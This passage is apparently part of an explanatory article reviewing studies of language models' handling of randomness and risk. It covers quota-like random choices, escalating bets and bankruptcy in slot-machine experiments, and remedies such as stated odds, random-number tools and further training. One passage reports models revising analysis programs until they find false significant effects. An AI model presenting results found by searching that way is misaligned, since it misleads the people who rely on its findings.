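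In a second task, the prompt told the model to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. In one condition, the model made ten choices in a row and could see its earlier ones. When the probabilities were equal, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 of 48 expected from a fair coin. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences.

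These models treated the probabilities as quotas, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it drew digits in an earlier experiment. An opponent who noticed the alternation could predict most of their next choices. As with made-up coin flips, this does not show that the models would predict alternation in coin flips they did not generate.

### Slot machines

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a slot machine that won 30 percent of the time and paid three times the bet. Each dollar bet therefore lost 10 cents on average, and the best decision was not to play. The models started with $100 and could stop at any point. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a bet between $5 and $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, across 32 versions of the prompt. Between 0 and 3 percent of the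 fixed-bet games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. With variable bets, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5 percent for Gemma-2-9B to 72 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

A small mistake about streaks could in principle cause such behaviour. Betting on the machine is profitable on average if the chance of a win is above one third, so a model would have a reason to bet if a run of losses raised its estimate of that chance from 0.30 to 0.34. The experiment recorded bets but not probability estimates, so any such mistake has to be inferred.

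The betting data do not show it clearly. With variable bets, the share of the balance that models bet rose by an average of 58 percent after a loss and 28 percent after a win. These averages count every fall as zero, so even bets that went up and down at random would produce an average rise. Part of the difference between losses and wins is also automatic. If a model bet $24 of $100 and then bet $24 again, its share would rise by 32 percent after a loss but be counted as no change after a win. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the share can rise automatically and treat the figure after losses as a measure of exposure to risk.

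In their written reasoning, five of the six models used phrases about winning back losses more often with variable bets. Phrases about patterns became more common in four models but less common in Gemini and in Llama, the model that went bankrupt most often. Keyword counts are a crude measure, and nobody checked these against human judgement, but they suggest that reasoning about recovering losses mattered more than reasoning about streaks.

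Appetite for risk and the instructions seem to explain more than mistaken forecasts do. In a related game, models could stop or choose among three losing gambles. Prompts that told the model to set its own goal nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent, and led models to choose the riskiest gamble more often. In the open-weight models' version, every gamble lost 10 percent on average and the prompts stated the odds, which leaves little room for a mistaken forecast. In another test with Llama-3.1-8B, the model went bankrupt 5 percent of the time when it chose its bet once and 85 percent when it could choose again each round. However, it played about two rounds on average in the first case and 16 in the second, so it had far more opportunities to lose.

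Models may also imitate gamblers they have read about. The researchers tested for imitation by putting an example game in the prompt, played by either a cautious or an escalating gambler. The example clearly mattered in only one of six combinations of commercial model and betting rule. With variable bets, Gemini went bankrupt in 21 percent of games after the cautious example and 52 percent after the escalating one. The researchers conclude that imitation explains little of the effect, but their experiment only tests copying from the prompt. A model that had learned how gamblers behave from novels and forums might go bankrupt just as often after either example, as Llama did.

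### Remedies

Stating the odds of the slot machine helped only a little. Prompts with more added instructions led to more bankruptcies, so the fair comparison is between prompts with the same number of instructions. Among these, prompts that gave both the payout and the chance of winning had a bankruptcy rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower across four models. But the rate was still 42 percent for prompts that gave both figures and had four added instructions.

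Telling the models what the odds implied worked better. Lee and colleagues added a statement that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was the best choice. With variable bets and a limit of $70, bankruptcy fell from 32 to 2 percent for Gemini and from 15 to 0 percent for Gemma. For Llama it fell only from 82 to 47 percent, and a forecasting error alone does not explain why a model would keep betting after reading that statement.

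Describing the process can even backfire when models make forecasts. When Bini and colleagues gave the three larger models the equation for the series and said that ρ lay between 0 and 1, the models' perceived persistence rose. Some of this increase may be correct. A forecaster who considers every value in that range equally likely would, on average, perceive a persistence of about 0.14 in an independent series after 40 values, because the range excludes the negative estimates that would otherwise balance the positive ones. Telling models to think as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to a separate set of questions about beliefs by only 3.3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

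More observations help only if the model uses them properly. The card-sorting models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* became less accurate as the conversation got longer, even though they kept receiving feedback. In the coin experiments of the previous section, some forecasts were still too extreme after 100 flips.

Tools can do the part of a task that a model does badly. Foster offered the models a random number generator. In the task with stated probabilities, they nearly always used it, and their average error fell from 16–19 percentage points to 1–3. In matching pennies, they also had to decide whether to randomise at all. Gemma 4 used the generator in only 7 percent of decisions in the versions with a larger prize for Row, and its play was far from equilibrium. Even with the generator available, an informed opponent could have earned 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium against four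 of the six models.

A model that writes a program can also count a thousand flips without forgetting any, but it can keep trying programs until one finds an apparent pattern. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured this risk in simulated experiments where the treatment had no effect. Eleven models each analysed 240 experiments, revising their program over ten rounds and seeing the result of each attempt. The models found a false effect in 9.6 to 12.5 percent of experiments, instead of the expected 5 percent.

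The rate fell to between 5.4 and 7.9 percent when the model had to finalize each program before seeing the next batch of data. It rose again when the researchers reran the same programs on all the data and reported the most significant result. The lower rate therefore came from finalizing the programs before seeing new data, not from better programs. These experiments involved treatments rather than sequences, but a model looking for a pattern in coin flips could also choose one to fit the flips it has already seen. The same rule would apply, so the model should state the pattern first and then test it on new flips.

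Further training is the most direct remedy because it changes the weights that produce the behaviour. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, both improved performance on bandit tasks. But its subtitle describes an "emergent exploitation bias", a tendency to stay with options that already look good, which helps when rewards are stable but is harmful when they change.

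*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects a prior that the researchers knew exactly. They trained small transformers on 9 million puzzle games played by a Bayesian player, controlling how often each rule appeared and how often it changed. They then rewarded the models for winning. When switches to a new rule were rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the expectation the models already had. Near the boundary between success and failure, the model in a given training run learned to switch either for every rule or for none.

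If a model abandons its usual rule in one attempt out of 1,000, and training compares eight attempts at a time, fewer than 1 percent of these groups contain an attempt that abandons the rule. In the other groups, training can only reward the model for following its usual rule.
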